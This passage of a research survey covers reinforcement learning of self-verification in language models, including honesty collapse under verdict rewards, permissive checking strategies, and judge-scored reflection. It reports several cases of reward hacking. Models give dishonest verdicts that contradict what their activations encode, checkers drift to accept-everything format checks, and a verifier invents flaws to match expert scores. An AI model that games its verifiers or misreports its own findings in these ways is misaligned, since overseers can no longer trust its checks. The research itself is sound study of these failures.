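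| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The threshold is only approximate, because most of the figures in the last two columns come from a single run and the gaps for code are wide. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most of the methods in earlier sections include this step, and it would move the threshold.

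Some runs that started with a ratio just below 1 survived because the model improved before its honesty collapsed entirely. On Datalog with shorter proofs and a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov then replaced the checker with a control lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery had the same average reward at the start but gave the model no incentive to improve its evidence. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

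The collapsed Datalog models could still distinguish derivable statements from underivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten collapsed models, the classifier ranked a derivable statement above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time.

A much larger reward for the honest verdict led the two code models to call more correct functions buggy. At a reward ratio of 3, they called 93% and 87% of buggy functions buggy, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Removing correct functions from the training data made this error worse, and one model trained this way soon called every correct function buggy.

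The simplest remedy is to require evidence for both verdicts where the task allows it. Datalog allows it, and models rewarded only for valid proofs of either verdict stayed at least 90% honest. Where only one verdict can be proved, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for the proof and reducing it once the model has improved. They tried this on Datalog with longer proofs, starting with the reward for valid proofs. Three runs stayed at least 67% honest after the switch to a less generous reward, whereas models trained on that second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

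These experiments trained models of at most 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps. They are relevant to self-checks because an outcome verifier can have the same blind spot. If a model writes a faulty program that passes all the tests, it must call the program correct to earn the verdict reward, even if it has found the fault.

### Checks that accept everything

Many scientific questions have no program that can grade a free-form solution. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on such questions, first with about 4,000 reference answers and then without any. For each question, the model writes several solutions and several strategies for checking them. A separate model with 235 billion parameters applies every strategy to every solution and returns a pass or a fail. A solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes.

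If every strategy passes every solution, all solutions receive a reward of 1, and the model can no longer learn to solve problems from the reward. Zhu's outcome-only agent lost its training signal in the same way, by approving nearly every query.

The reward for strategies partly explains why permissive ones can win. A strategy's reward is the share of bad solutions it rejects, but this is negated if it rejects any good solution. Without reference answers, a solution counts as good if at least 80% of the strategies accept it. Suppose four solutions are good and four are bad, and a careful strategy rejects three of the bad ones. Its reward is +0.75 if it accepts all four good solutions and −0.75 if it doesn't. If it has an independent 80% chance of accepting each good solution, it accepts all four only 41% of the time, and its average reward is about −0.14. A format check that accepts everything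 gets a higher reward, 0.

He and colleagues' theoretical argument uses a simpler reward that rewards acceptance directly, which exaggerates the incentive. But their experiment did find a drift in the expected direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the consensus reward alone, its strategies became very similar and overly simple, often amounting to format checks. They showed this by mapping the strategies by meaning, which measures how similar the strategies are but not how many wrong solutions they accept. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 63.27%, the same as before the consensus training.

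Two terms were added to the reward for strategies to counter the drift. One rewards strategies close to the group's average meaning, to discourage irrelevant checks, and the other rewards strategies that differ from that average in different directions. Variety helped in one example, where a solution to a chemistry problem gave a distillation column six plates. A broad check of the solution's steps passed it, but a separate plate-by-plate calculation showed that six were too few.

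The new terms raised average accuracy on three sets of tests from 44.41% to 44.96%. Dropping the initial training on reference answers had a larger effect, lowering the score without those terms to 43.49%, below the untrained model's 43.94%. Even a small set of labelled questions seems to protect better than rewarding variety, since a model could still write strategies about different subjects that all accept the same wrong solution. When every question has a reference answer, a check that accepts everything earns no more than the constant-verdict baseline.

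### True verdicts with bad reasons

A reference answer shows whether a verdict is correct, but not whether the reasoning behind it makes sense. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives three examples from an untrained Qwen3-8B checking its own solutions. In one, the problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The model's solution gives 54, but the correct answer is 48. When checking this solution, the model gives the verdict "incorrect", then calculates 54 again and concludes that the solution's answer is right.

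A verdict reward would give this check full credit. In the other two examples, the model also rejects a wrong answer while endorsing it in the text. The model wasn't trained with verdict rewards, so these examples show flaws that such a reward can miss rather than flaws it causes. Wu and Raghunathan don't report how common these cases are.

Bad reasons do the most harm when the model uses them to revise its answer. Wu and Raghunathan measured this on problems that a model normally solved less than 20% of the time. They gave the model the true verdict on each attempt and varied only the explanation. Explanations from the untrained checker raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong. Explanations from a checker trained with their method added another 3.2 points.

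One method has a copy of the model write critiques while seeing the reference solution, then trains the model to write similar critiques without seeing it. After twenty rounds of checking and revising, this raised accuracy on one set of problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts helped much less. The trained checker could still give bad reasons for a correct verdict. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer but objected to an elapsed time of 140 hours, then gave 140 hours as the right figure.

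Another remedy is to score the content of the check. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, use a language model such as GPT-4o as the judge. (This Wang is neither of the two in earlier sections.) Their method, RLERR, has five principles:

- Truthfulness: the reflection correctly judges whether the earlier step was right.
- Constructiveness: it proposes a valid correction or next step.
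- Specificity: it identifies exactly where the error is.
- Substantiveness: it tests the reasoning, for example by deriving a formula again.
- Information gain: it breaks a repetitive loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

The judge reads the whole response and gives a score from 0 to 10. Approving a wrong step or rejecting a right one caps the score at 2. A reflection that only repeats faulty logic gets 3 to 5, and one that finds and fixes an error gets 6 to 8. The highest scores go to insights such as checking the work by a different method.

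Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on its own successful critiques, which raised its average accuracy on four tests from 58.5% to 61.7%. RLERR then raised it to 65.1%. They also had the model critique and correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The trained model corrected nine wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Before any of this training, it had corrected one and made two wrong.

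The contribution of the judge's score is less clear. In an ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with either the outcome reward or the judge's score alone levelled off at 42% to 44% on AIME 2024, while training with both peaked near 49%. But in the main results, the finished model scored 44.2% on the same test, barely above the range for either reward alone.

Shao and colleagues addressed the same weakness in DeepSeekMath-V2 by training a second model to check the verifier. The verifier lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward originally depended on how close its score was to a human expert's. It could therefore invent flaws in a flawed proof and still earn full reward if its score was right. The second model, a meta-verifier trained on experts' ratings of these analyses, rates whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and the verifier's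 reward was multiplied by that rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. This suggests that the verifier gave better reasons for equally accurate scores, but the ratings came from the meta-verifier used in training. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier and found little effect on their revision task, though a general-purpose model may be a poor substitute for one trained on experts' ratings.

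An AI judge that can't tell whether an answer is right can end up rewarding self-checks for how they look. Under RLERR's rubric, a judge that knows 41 is wrong gives "Wait, let me check. Yes, 41" at most 2 points, whereas a presence bonus would reward the check anyway. But the RLERR prompt gives the judge only the question and the response, not the reference answer. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their model's solutions, it accepted most of the wrong answers. A judge that makes this mistake could give a high score to a false confirmation, especially one that seems to use a second method. The rubric also has no score for a response without any reflection, so the model may learn to include reflection even when it has nothing useful to check.

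Wang and colleagues measure effective reflection by counting words such as "wait" and calculating what share of them occur in correct answers. That share can rise simply because the model gets more answers right, so it can't settle the question. A better test would compare the judge's scores with the outcome verifier's results on the same reflections.

The multiplication in DeepSeekMath-V2 limits the damage, because a persuasive analysis gets little reward if its proof score is far from the expert's. On problems with reference answers, RLERR could similarly use the outcome verifier to check whether a verdict on the final answer is true, and leave only the other four principles to the judge.
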